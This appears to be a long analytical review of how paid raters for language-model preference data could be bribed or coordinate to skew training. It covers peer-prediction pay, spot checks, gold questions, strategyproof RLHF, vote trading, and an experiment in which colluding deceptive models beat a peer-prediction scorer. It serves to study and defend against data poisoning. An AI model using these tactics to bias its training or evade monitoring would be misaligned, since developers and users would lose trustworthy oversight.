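*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) distinguishes bribes paid for following instructions from bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. Paying for success might appeal to someone who can't see raters' labels but can test the finished model. They could promise each rater a bonus if the model ends up praising their company. But one rater's labels barely affect that outcome, so a rater could label honestly and still collect the bonus if enough others don't. Such a bribe would work better on a manager who controls many accounts.

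It is also unclear how often the P + epsilon attack would work on real people. Buterin notes that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic SchellingCoin design may be somewhat resistant. It also mentions the common defence of paying voters in a token that would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. UMA is the best-known system that does this.

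### The UMA votes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, settles disputed outcomes through UMA, whose token holders vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration by the end of the month. The market settled as "yes" although nobody had signed a deal. When bettors challenged this, a large token holder voted "yes" and the result stood, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome had gone against its users' expectations.

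Accounts of the vote differ. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* identifies a holder, BornTooLate.Eth, with more than 1.3 million tokens and reports that nobody appeared to have made much money. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a researcher who alleged on X that one person had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, or 25% of the votes, and had profited from the false result. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that UMA's supporters denied the vote was an attack.

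The large holder voted with their own tokens, so this is not a known case of vote buying. Even 25% of the votes would not be a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" as well. Those holders may have believed "yes" was the right answer or expected it to win. A basic weakness of paying people to agree is that the payments alone can't separate these two motives.

The case does show that voting can produce a disputed result even if the voters' tokens may lose value when people lose trust. Some questions are also hard for honest voters to answer. In December 2025, token holders voted on whether Polymarket's own US platform had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers. Traders had bet more than $59 million on the answer, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

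### Crowds that include hostile raters

Some raters may want to spoil the data whatever the vendor pays them. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, looked for rules that keep the other raters honest. In their model, a share α of the raters can see one another's judgements, coordinate and report anything they like. The rest want to earn as much as possible.

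Their simplest rule pairs each rater with a random other rater and pays for the statistical dependence between their reports. With two evenly matched answers and raters who are right 80% of the time, honest raters would earn about 0.18 points, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. But hostile partners can distort these payments. Even with very many raters and items, the proof guarantees only that honest raters earn within about 4α of the best possible pay, where α is the share of raters who are hostile. If that share is 4.5%, the possible shortfall is 0.18 points, as large as the whole payment, so the guarantee is useless.

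The paper's more advanced rule compares a rater with all the others, using a statistical method that limits how much a small group of corrupted raters can distort the result. Its error shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. The proof requires fewer than one rater in 900 to be hostile, or about 33 people in a workforce of 30,000. Better statistical methods would raise this limit, and the rule may tolerate more hostile raters than the proof allows. The rule also assumes that raters have similar abilities and that each judges at least as many items as there are other raters. A vendor could make the second condition easier to meet by applying the rule to a smaller sample of raters.

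The marked-item scheme would break another assumption. Schoenebeck and colleagues let hostile raters coordinate however they like, but assume that the others apply the same strategy to every item. A rater who is generally honest but gives the flattering answer when a certain company comes up fits neither group. If hostile raters started such a plan, self-interested ones might find it profitable to join.

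The guarantee also covers only the raters who respond to pay. Hostile raters can still submit false labels, and the paper leaves detecting and punishing them to future work. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, make the same distinction. They expect incentives to have little effect on people who want to sabotage the results, but think the right payments could break up a group that colludes for money. Their method occasionally buys a trusted answer, because they consider collusion impossible to detect without one.

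A few trusted answers can also help correct for dishonest ratings. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, workers rate items made by other workers, and an unknown group may rate dishonestly. A manager who personally checks a small number of items can still pick out almost all of the good items overall.

### Why outside money is a different problem

A bribed rater weighs what the vendor pays for honesty against what the buyer pays for lying. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) observes that peer prediction models generally leave out any interest people have in how others use their reports. That omission also matters for raters with their own opinions about what the model should say.

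Jurca and Faltings allow for outside gains by having the site set how much more a reviewer earns for honesty than for lying. This margin must be high enough to outweigh whatever the reviewer could get from elsewhere. But the payments grow in proportion to the margin. In the plumber example, a $1 margin costs about $1.40 per honest review, so a $10 margin would cost about $14. The site also has to guess how much a briber might offer.

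The vendor's costs would rise much faster than the buyer's, because the vendor doesn't know which items the buyer cares about. To outweigh a bribe of $10 per marked item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the vendor would have to set b at about $56, so that honest raters earned an average of $10 per item. That comes to $1 million on a project with 100,000 labels, while the buyer who needs 170 votes would spend $1,700.

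The vendor could offset the larger agreement payments by cutting raters' fixed pay. Careful raters would then bear the risk, losing $56 on about 16% of items through bad luck.

Bribing a rater still costs somewhat more under agreement payments than under a flat fee, because a rater on a flat fee loses no pay by giving the buyer's answer. But the threat of losing the job probably matters more. In the example with 17 bribed raters, each sees only about ten marked items and gives up $18 in agreement pay when b is $10. If a rater earns $133 a day, expects 100 more days of work and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss from being fired is $665.

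## Payment rules tested on people and language models

The calculations about agreement payments assume that raters will find and use whichever way of reporting pays best. Researchers have tested some payment rules on people recruited online, and one group has applied peer prediction to language models. These experiments show how people respond to the payer's own rules. None of them offered anyone a bribe, so they are only indirect evidence about purchased influence.

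### A trick-or-treat game

For *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people in the United States play a game on Mechanical Turk. In the game, children visit a house on Halloween where either 20% or 70% of the sweets are M&M's, with equal probability, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each player according to what the whole group reported.

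In four versions of the game, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds under payment rules like Jurca and Faltings's, which make honest reporting an equilibrium. The players couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' reports. In the fifth version, each person played alone for a fixed 90 cents a round. Everyone received $1 plus their average earnings per round.

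| Version | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all name the same sweet | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 15% |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 32% at the start |
| Naming the same sweet isn't stable | about $0.90 | $0.80 | 20% |
| Naming the same sweet pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | 16% |
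| Fixed pay, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | about two thirds |

In the first version, the share of groups in which everyone claimed to have M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. In the second, 36% of groups ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet. The third and fourth versions stopped nearly all groups from settling on a single sweet, but none of those groups ended with everyone telling the truth. In the fourth version, players averaged 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents an honest group would expect, so lying may have been sensible.

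The comparison with fixed pay doesn't isolate the effect of the payment rule, because the fixed-pay players also had no group to coordinate with. Workers might have feared that a false report would get their work rejected, so the instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet, a reassurance that a labelling vendor is unlikely to give its raters.

Kong and colleagues also object that reporting the sweet took almost no effort, and that the players saw only the payments, whereas a real surveyor would have told them that honesty was an equilibrium. The first objection seems stronger, because peer prediction is meant to make people do work they would skip for a flat fee. Gao, Mao and colleagues themselves suggest that the rules may do better when honesty takes much more effort than lying. Telling players about the honest equilibrium might have helped in the fourth version, where honesty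 paid better than everyone naming the same sweet. In the first version, honesty would still have paid 59 cents a round less than everyone claiming M&M's.

The experiment also didn't test the later rules that subtract chance agreement, under which always giving the same answer earns nothing. Other results have been more encouraging. In a survey that Gao, Mao and colleagues describe, psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when the survey used the Bayesian truth serum than when it didn't.

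### Adding agreement payments to spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that when a vendor can check some labels against trusted answers, paying raters for agreement on the unchecked labels can make things worse. In their model, each rater can spend effort judging an item's quality, or can effortlessly observe a feature that is unrelated to quality and looks the same to everyone. A payment rule designed without knowing the probabilities in advance can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of that feature, so it can't guarantee that careful judgement pays best.

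For example, suppose a rater gets $30 for matching the trusted answer on a checked item, and reading an item takes 90 cents' worth of effort. Careful raters match 80% of the time, while raters who just pick the longer answer match half the time. If unchecked items pay a fixed fee and the vendor checks a share p of items, reading is worthwhile when

p × $30 × (0.8 − 0.5) ≥ $0.90,

which means checking at least 10% of items.

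Now suppose the vendor pays for unchecked items under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at $10 a point. If everyone reads carefully, each rater earns $1.80 per unchecked item, but if everyone picks the longer answer, each earns $5. For careful reading to pay the group better, the checks must make up for this $3.20 difference as well as the effort. The condition becomes

$9p ≥ $0.90 + $3.20(1 − p),

and the vendor has to check about 34% of items. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the check rate is never lower with agreement payments than without them, provided that the free feature gives raters a stable way to coordinate that pays better than honesty when effort costs nothing and nobody checks. They show that this condition holds for every rule they know of that works without prior knowledge of the probabilities.

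The result depends on requiring honesty to be the best outcome for the whole group. If each rater expects the others to read, agreement payments make reading worthwhile without any checks, because picking the longer answer earns nothing on average against an honest partner. Whether checks are needed therefore depends on what raters expect of each other. The trick-or-treat game gives some reason for pessimism, since many groups found a profitable pattern without talking.

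Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, write that their results "refute, or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In the simulations they cite, peer prediction responded to raters' effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks did, as long as raters were already working fairly hard. But they assume that raters honestly report what they see and choose only how much effort to make. Their model leaves out raters who coordinate on a feature they can spot without effort, so the two papers don't really contradict each other.

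Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that spot checks with a fixed fee were also effective in practice, over three years in a large class whose students graded each other's work. But the students earned marks, and the theory treats rewards as free to the payer. A vendor paying in dollars would also care how large the rewards had to be.

### What a spot check can deter

Rare checks can deter dishonesty if the penalty is large enough. Xu and colleagues point out that pay usually can't go below zero, which rules out heavy fines. But a vendor can dismiss a rater, who then loses future earnings.

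If the vendor checks a share q of labels and a rater caught lying loses L, each dishonest label has an expected cost of qL, so a rater who accepts a smaller bribe loses money on average. If the vendor checks 5% of labels and L is $400, or about three days' pay at Mercor's average of about $133 a day, a bribe has to exceed $20 per label to be worth taking. For a rater who could replace a blocked account for $70, the price one seller quoted to AlgorithmWatch's reporters, that threshold would be only $3.50.

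In theory, this is much cheaper than paying for agreement. On a project with 100,000 labels, agreement payments large enough to outweigh a $10 bribe cost $1 million. With L at $400, the vendor could deter the same bribe by checking 2.5% of labels. Checking those 2,500 labels would cost $50,000 at $20 per trusted answer. The threat of dismissal adds almost nothing to the vendor's costs as long as raters behave.

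But the formula relies on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the vendor checks the labels the buyer wants, that raters can't recognise the checks, and that a wrong answer proves dishonesty.

The items a buyer wants to influence may never be checked. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold questions that look like ordinary ones but have nearly certain answers. They selected the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. This is a sensible way to catch people who aren't reading, but it leaves out close calls, which are the cheapest preferences to flip. If the checking rate q is 5% overall but zero on close comparisons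 that mention a certain company, any bribe is enough to buy those labels.

Colluders can also share the known answers to gold questions, which vendors often have to reuse because trusted answers are expensive. A manager with 40 of a project's 1,000 accounts would rarely see an ordinary item on more than one of them, but a gold question that everyone gets would reach all 40. The manager could then spot the gold questions, tell the workers to answer those correctly and sell their answers to the rest. The vendor could prevent this by having an expert grade a random sample of labels after raters submit them, since nobody can recognise those checks in advance.

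Honest mistakes are a harder problem. If an honest rater disagrees with the trusted answer 20% of the time, the vendor can't dismiss people after one miss. At a 5% check rate, a rater who submits 1,000 labels faces 50 checks, and only about one honest rater in 70,000 would pass them all. If the vendor instead dismisses people who miss at least 16 of the 50, it loses about 3% of its honest raters. A rater who takes bribes on ten of the 1,000 labels and is otherwise honest raises their risk of dismissal from about 3.1% to 4.2%, even if all ten lies count as wrong answers. With L at $400, the added risk costs the rater less than 50 cents per bribed label, compared with $20 in the simple formula.

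Very clear gold questions would reduce honest mistakes, but a buyer is least likely to care about those questions. A vendor might do better by having experts review a suspicious rater's work on one subject, where a pattern of lies would be easier to see than among 1,000 mixed labels.

### Monitoring preference annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many checks it takes to recognise a careless rater. The paper assumes that such a rater reads some items and answers the others at random. For three of four public preference datasets, even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater to reach a reasonable error rate. The fourth, which consisted mostly of clear comparisons, needed far fewer. If each rater labels 1,000 items a week, a company might need experts to check several hundred of them, and at that point it could simply pay the experts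 to do the labelling.

Close calls explain the large numbers. If 60% of careful people prefer A, a careful rater agrees with an expert 52% of the time, and a coin-flipper does so 50% of the time. If the company used only such items, it would need nearly 7,000 checks to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

The same paper proposes showing raters some comparisons twice. In its model, a rater who reads everything but has to guess the second time on 10% of the repeats will give the same label 95% of the time. One who reads only 80% of the items will do so 86% of the time. The check needs no expert and doesn't penalise anyone for having unusual tastes. But it's no use against bribery, because a rater who always chooses the answer that flatters a company will be perfectly consistent. It also misses raters who always pick the longer answer, for the same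 reason.

Both papers by Liu and colleagues also study how pay should depend on the results of checks. A single bonus for passing encourages raters to do just enough to pass, and as more checks make the test more accurate, they can safely aim closer to the pass mark. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, the company's loss from not seeing raters' effort therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n checks. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with steadily rising pay. These results come from theory and existing datasets, and the paper didn't test the payments on raters.

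Liu, Cai and colleagues recruited only 90 people, on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two answers for nine prompts, two of which were gold questions. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like the rest for 45 people and contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2" for the other 45.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, people who passed | Accuracy on other items, people who failed |
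|---|---|---|
| Looks like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones slightly better than the instructed questions did, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. With so few participants, the difference could easily be chance. The instructed questions may also have misled some careful people, because the answer they were told to select was sometimes the more harmful one. Someone who followed the main instruction to choose the safer answer would have failed those questions.

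The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, since both groups could earn it. Testing that would mean offering the bonus to some people and not others, then comparing all their labels. The seven ordinary questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results are weak evidence about close calls.

### Peer prediction among language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without showing the method any correct answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, often a very small one, then estimates how likely another participant's answer is, first without seeing the answer under evaluation and then after seeing it. The score is

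ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

An answer scores ln 4, or about 1.39, if seeing it raises the estimated probability of another model's answer from 1% to 4%. An answer that makes other models' answers harder to predict gets a negative score.

In the training experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

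In the evaluation tests, the method was often better at recognising deceptive answers when the scoring model was much smaller than the models it scored. The researchers suggest that a weak scoring model relies more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score.

The method was much less reliable on some subjects. Average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across mathematical topics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Preference labels often concern matters of taste, which are probably closer to the humanities than to mathematics. In a test on individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness also varied with the size of the scoring model. It was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

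Groups of deceptive models could also defeat the method. When at least half of the four participants were deceptive and a 7-billion-parameter model scored their answers, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. The method worked better with a smaller scoring model, but Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

These results show that peer prediction scores can be a useful training signal for models, but they don't establish how paid people would behave. The deceptive models lied because the researchers had told or trained them to, and the models didn't have to decide whether honest work was worth the effort. During training, an algorithm changed the model's parameters to favour higher-scoring answers. A person who sees the same payment rule can ignore it, misunderstand it, ask colleagues how to beat it or accept money from someone else. The trick-or-treat players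 changed their behaviour within 20 rounds in a direction the designers didn't want.

### Whether pay weakens raters' own motivation

All these schemes try to improve ratings by changing what people earn. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that relying heavily on pay can weaken people's own reasons for doing good work. A platform then has to offer more money and tighten its controls, which makes contributors focus even more on finishing quickly, and some turn to chatbots.

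The best-known evidence Santy and colleagues cite is a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some expected a reward for drawing, some received one unexpectedly and some got nothing. After the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one spent much less time drawing than the others. The pictures they had drawn for the reward were also slightly worse. Santy and colleagues also cite 1971 research on how outside control can make a task feel like an obligation, and the example of Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers produce high-quality work.

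Rating chatbot answers for a living is very different from drawing for fun. Most raters presumably wouldn't do the job without pay, while Wikipedia editors choose subjects that interest them. Santy and colleagues also cite several studies that support the opposite view, that higher pay brings more effort and better work. So the argument is more persuasive against constant monitoring and payment by results than against paying people well.

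In the trick-or-treat game, people were more honest when their pay didn't depend on what they said, which fits the argument. But self-interest explains much of the result equally well, because lying together often paid better than honesty. To separate the two explanations, a vendor could pay some raters for agreement for a few weeks, return them to a flat fee, and check whether their work was worse than before the experiment. If it was, agreement payments might also make bribery easier by teaching raters to think of each label as something to sell.

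## Raters who want to change the model: results on strategyproof training

Some raters care how the trained model behaves. One may want a chatbot to share their politics, and another may expect a bonus if it praises a company. The payment rules discussed so far mostly assume that raters want only the vendor's money. Researchers have also looked for ways to combine ratings so that people with a stake in the model have no reason to lie.

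### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain looks likely. The weather forecaster she consults gets a small kickback if she rents the hall. Suppose the town pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − (r − x)²), where r is the forecast chance of rain and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster with no other interest does best by being honest. But if the mayor rents the hall whenever the forecast is above 50%, a forecaster who believes the chance is 45% loses only 36 cents on average by reporting 51%, which a $1 kickback more than covers.

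Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster an amount that cancels the outside interest. If the town adds $1 whenever the ceremony goes to the park, the forecaster no longer cares where it takes place. But the town has to know the size of the kickback. If it knows only a range, it can limit how much the forecaster misreports, but it generally can't guarantee honesty. A labelling vendor would rarely know what a bribe was worth, and if it did, it would presumably dismiss the rater. Ratings on matters of taste also can't be scored against a later event, such as whether it rained.

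### When one rater can gain by lying

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) change the training method and leave payments aside. In their model, k raters each label n comparisons. Each answer has d features, such as detail and caution, and a rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Honest raters choose according to their true weights, with randomness that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater chooses as if they had different weights.

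The training method uses the labels to produce a policy, a rule for choosing answers. A rater's return is the average value of the answers it chooses, according to the rater's true weights, and the developer wants to maximize the average return across raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their own expected return by labelling according to false weights, whatever labels the others submit.

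MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes for the least satisfied rater, is not strategyproof. Suppose answer X scores 1/2 for both detail and caution, while answer Y scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for caution. Maya cares only about detail, and Tom cares about both equally.

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Maya, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Maya, pretending to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 |

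If both are honest, the method picks X, because the less satisfied rater gets 0.5 from X and 0.375 from Y. If Maya pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, X appears to be worth nothing to her and the method picks Y. Her true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (If the model can alternate between the answers, the same lie raises it only to about 0.64.)

Raters choose between answers without reporting how strongly they prefer one, but they can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently. Choosing one answer 99% of the time instead of 60% raises the implied gap between the two answers' scores from 0.41 to 4.6.

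Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under another existing method, which adds up the raters' estimated values. Suppose ten raters each value X at 0.099 and Y at 0, while an eleventh, Maya, values Y at 0.01 and X at 0. If raters can claim values of up to 1, Maya can claim 1 for Y, which exceeds the other ten raters' total of 0.99 for X. The method then chooses Y, and the total true value falls from 0.99 to 0.01. In the proof, the strategic rater does this by pretending to value a feature of her preferred option that no rater cares about.

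This example works only because one rater can claim to care more than all the others combined. A tighter limit on the strength of each rater's preferences would reduce the damage. Training on one pool of labels also limits each rater's influence to their share of the labels.

### Why honesty can be expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method can fall short of the best average return by at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of raters and each rater's favourite answer is worth 1. With ten raters, the shortfall can be at least 0.9, however many labels they provide.

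The proof rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a voting rule has three or more possible winners and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. Any election can be rewritten as a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is an answer with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule, which must either be a dictatorship or choose between only two of the answers.

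If the dictator among ten raters slightly prefers X to Y, while the other nine love Y and get nothing from X, the dictatorship picks X. The average return is 0.1, although Y would have given nearly 1. A method that only chooses between two fixed answers does just as badly when nobody likes either of them.

Choosing a dictator at random doesn't avoid the problem. If ten raters have ten different favourites but all like the same second choice nearly as much, a random rater's favourite again gives an average of 0.1, while that second choice gives nearly 1. These are worst cases, and a random dictator does no harm when everyone has the same favourite.

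### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the theorem by restricting the problem and using medians instead of averages. Suppose five raters' weights on flattering a certain company are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean is −0.06 and the median is −0.1, so training on either would discourage the model from flattering the company. If the last rater's labels imply a weight of 5 instead of 0.2, the mean rises to 0.9, but the median stays at −0.1.

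Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone.
2. Find the range of weights that would fit those labels reasonably well. The range shrinks as the rater labels more comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing every combination of weights within their ranges.
4. Judge each policy by the least favourable set of medians, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

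The method assumes that the developer can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. The best policy then turns a feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. A rater on the losing side gains nothing by exaggerating, and voting for the other side can only hurt them.

This assumption rules out the elections in the impossibility proof, where choosing one answer means giving up the others. It is also unrealistic for many features, because a chatbot that gives more detail will usually write longer answers.

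The guarantee is only approximate because the method can get the sign of a weak preference wrong when labels are limited, and a rater might exaggerate to prevent that. With high probability, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term. Quadrupling the labels per rater halves this limit. The number κ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The comparisons have to cover every policy the method might choose, not just the best one, because a lie could make the method choose any of them.

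The method also needs more data as the number of raters grows. One term in the upper bound on its shortfall is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater labels. With ten times as many raters, each would have to label 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

The proof that the method approaches the best policy relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. This is true if the weights are distributed symmetrically. But if 60% of raters have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 4, the mean is 1 and the median stays at −1 however many raters there are. The method would keep penalizing a feature that raters value on average, so the result needs an extra condition.

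### What a buyer could do

The definition of strategyproof covers one rater who changes their labels while everyone else's stay the same, and it takes each rater's wishes as given. A rater who will earn a large bonus if the model praises a company wants that praise, and the median method encourages them to say so. The method can limit the influence of each bribed rater, but it doesn't stop anyone from bribing several.

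Suppose 60 of 100 raters dislike flattery of the company and 40 like it. A buyer who bribes raters at random needs about 17 to change the majority, the same one-sixth threshold as for a simple vote. A buyer who knows which 60 dislike it needs to bribe only 11 of them.

Raters could also form a coalition without a buyer. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that a median vote on a single scale resists manipulation even by groups, if everyone has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. But taking a separate median for each feature does not always resist groups, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes, because raters can trade votes on one feature for votes on another.

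In the following example, the model turns each feature up (+1) or down (−1). A rater's return is their weight on each feature multiplied by its setting, summed over all features.

| Rater | Weights on three features | Return if all are honest | Return after Maya and Tom trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 3, −1, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Tom | −1, 3, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Ann | −1, −1, 3 | −1 | −5 |

If everyone votes honestly, each feature loses two votes to one. But if Maya and Tom vote for each other's features, both features win and Ann is worse off.

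Even the stronger result for a single scale doesn't cover bribery. It assumes that raters won't join a coalition that leads to an outcome they like less, but a buyer can pay them to do so.

### Drawing a rater at random

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a lottery in which the model answers each question the way a randomly drawn rater would want. This is strategyproof because a rater's report only matters when the lottery picks that rater. Having the model settle each question by a separate vote is also strategyproof, provided that extra support never hurts an answer.

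They also show that, in their model, ordinary RLHF on pooled labels has the same average effect as drawing a random labeller for each question. Ordinary RLHF is therefore strategyproof if honest raters always choose the answer they prefer. If they choose it only 60% of the time, a rater can gain influence by choosing it every time, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model.

But Wojtowicz and colleagues treat each use of the model as a choice between two answers, whereas a real chatbot has many possible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that pooled training can act like a Borda count, an election in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. If Maya prefers A to B and B to C, and B is A's main rival, she can help A by falsely labelling C as better than B.

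In theory, the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares deeply about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited fraction of the benefit on four sets of real preferences, including 2,387 people's ratings of language model answers.

Bribing raters also has different effects under a lottery than under a majority vote, as shown below for a case where 60% of honest raters prefer a critical answer and 40% prefer a flattering one.

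| Share of raters bribed | Flattering answers under a lottery | Flattering answers under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 46% | 0 |
| 20% | 52% | 100% |

The lottery suits a buyer who would be happy with a little extra publicity.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes full strategyproofness as too restrictive and offers a weaker guarantee, that a group has no reason to misstate its favourite answer if it only wants the model to give that answer as often as possible. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a method that sorts people into groups with similar preferences and trains a separate model for each group. Bribed raters would then mainly affect the model for the group they appeared to belong to.

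### Charging groups for their influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. Each group reports what it values. Without charges, a group can usually gain by exaggerating its dislike of the answers it wants least.

Their solution extends a standard method called VCG, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. Suppose group 1 values model X at 10, while groups 2 and 3 value model Y at 6 and 3. X wins 10 to 9, and group 1 pays 9, the value the others lose. If group 2 claims Y is worth 8, Y wins, but group 2 pays 7 for a model it values at 6.

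The method can still fail if groups collude. If groups 2 and 3 both claim that Y is worth 20 to them, Y wins and neither group pays anything, because either group's claim alone would have been enough for Y to win.

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. They tried two simple ways of exaggerating, and each group did better after charges by being honest. Calculating the charges exactly requires an extra training run for each group, though the researchers suggest approximations that need less computation. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the approach to participants who only compare options, and tests it in simulated electricity markets.

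These designs suit customers who pay to shape a model. Hired raters expect the vendor to pay them, and few would accept a charge for influencing the result.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reward raters with influence over the model. Raters estimate how likely users are to prefer each answer. Once the developer learns which answer users preferred, it multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − αE, where E is the rater's average squared error and α controls how quickly the weights change. Raters maximize their expected weight by reporting their probabilities honestly.

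With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. A rater who correctly reports probabilities of 80% has an average error of 0.16, while one who always reports 50% has an error of 0.25. By the end, the first rater has about three times the weight of the second.

Hao and Duan assume that raters want weight for its own sake. But a rater could also gain weight on ordinary items and use it to influence the model on a few important ones. Suppose 1% of items mention a certain company, and users prefer the critical answer 60% of the time. If a rater always reports complete certainty that users will prefer the flattering answer, their error on those items rises from 0.24 to 0.60. After 100 rounds, they lose only about 4% of their weight by doing this.

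The same assumption explains why Hao and Duan find that the median encourages lying. They assume raters want the system to choose their own report as the median, so they all try to converge on the same number. Raters who care about the model's behaviour have no reason to do that. Hao and Duan tested their method only on simulated preferences.

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a rater loses weight relative to honest raters if their average bias exceeds twice an honest rater's average error. The paper treats a rater within this limit as effectively harmless, but the limit applies only to the average. If honest ratings are off by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2. A rater could be completely wrong about one company on 1% of items and have an average bias of only 0.01.

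### Choosing who rates what

None of these methods helps if someone manipulates which raters get which items. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used people's past ratings to predict who would be strict about which items, then assigned the items to push a model in a chosen direction. Every rating was honest, everyone kept the same workload and each item had the same number of raters.

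In one test, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot responses. The share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.6% to 72.4%. With different items from the same data, it rose only from 0% to 5%. In a larger test, the estimated rise was 6 percentage points, but the margin of error included zero. The effect was more consistent for ratings of hazards in road videos, where assignments could raise or lower the model's predictions by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

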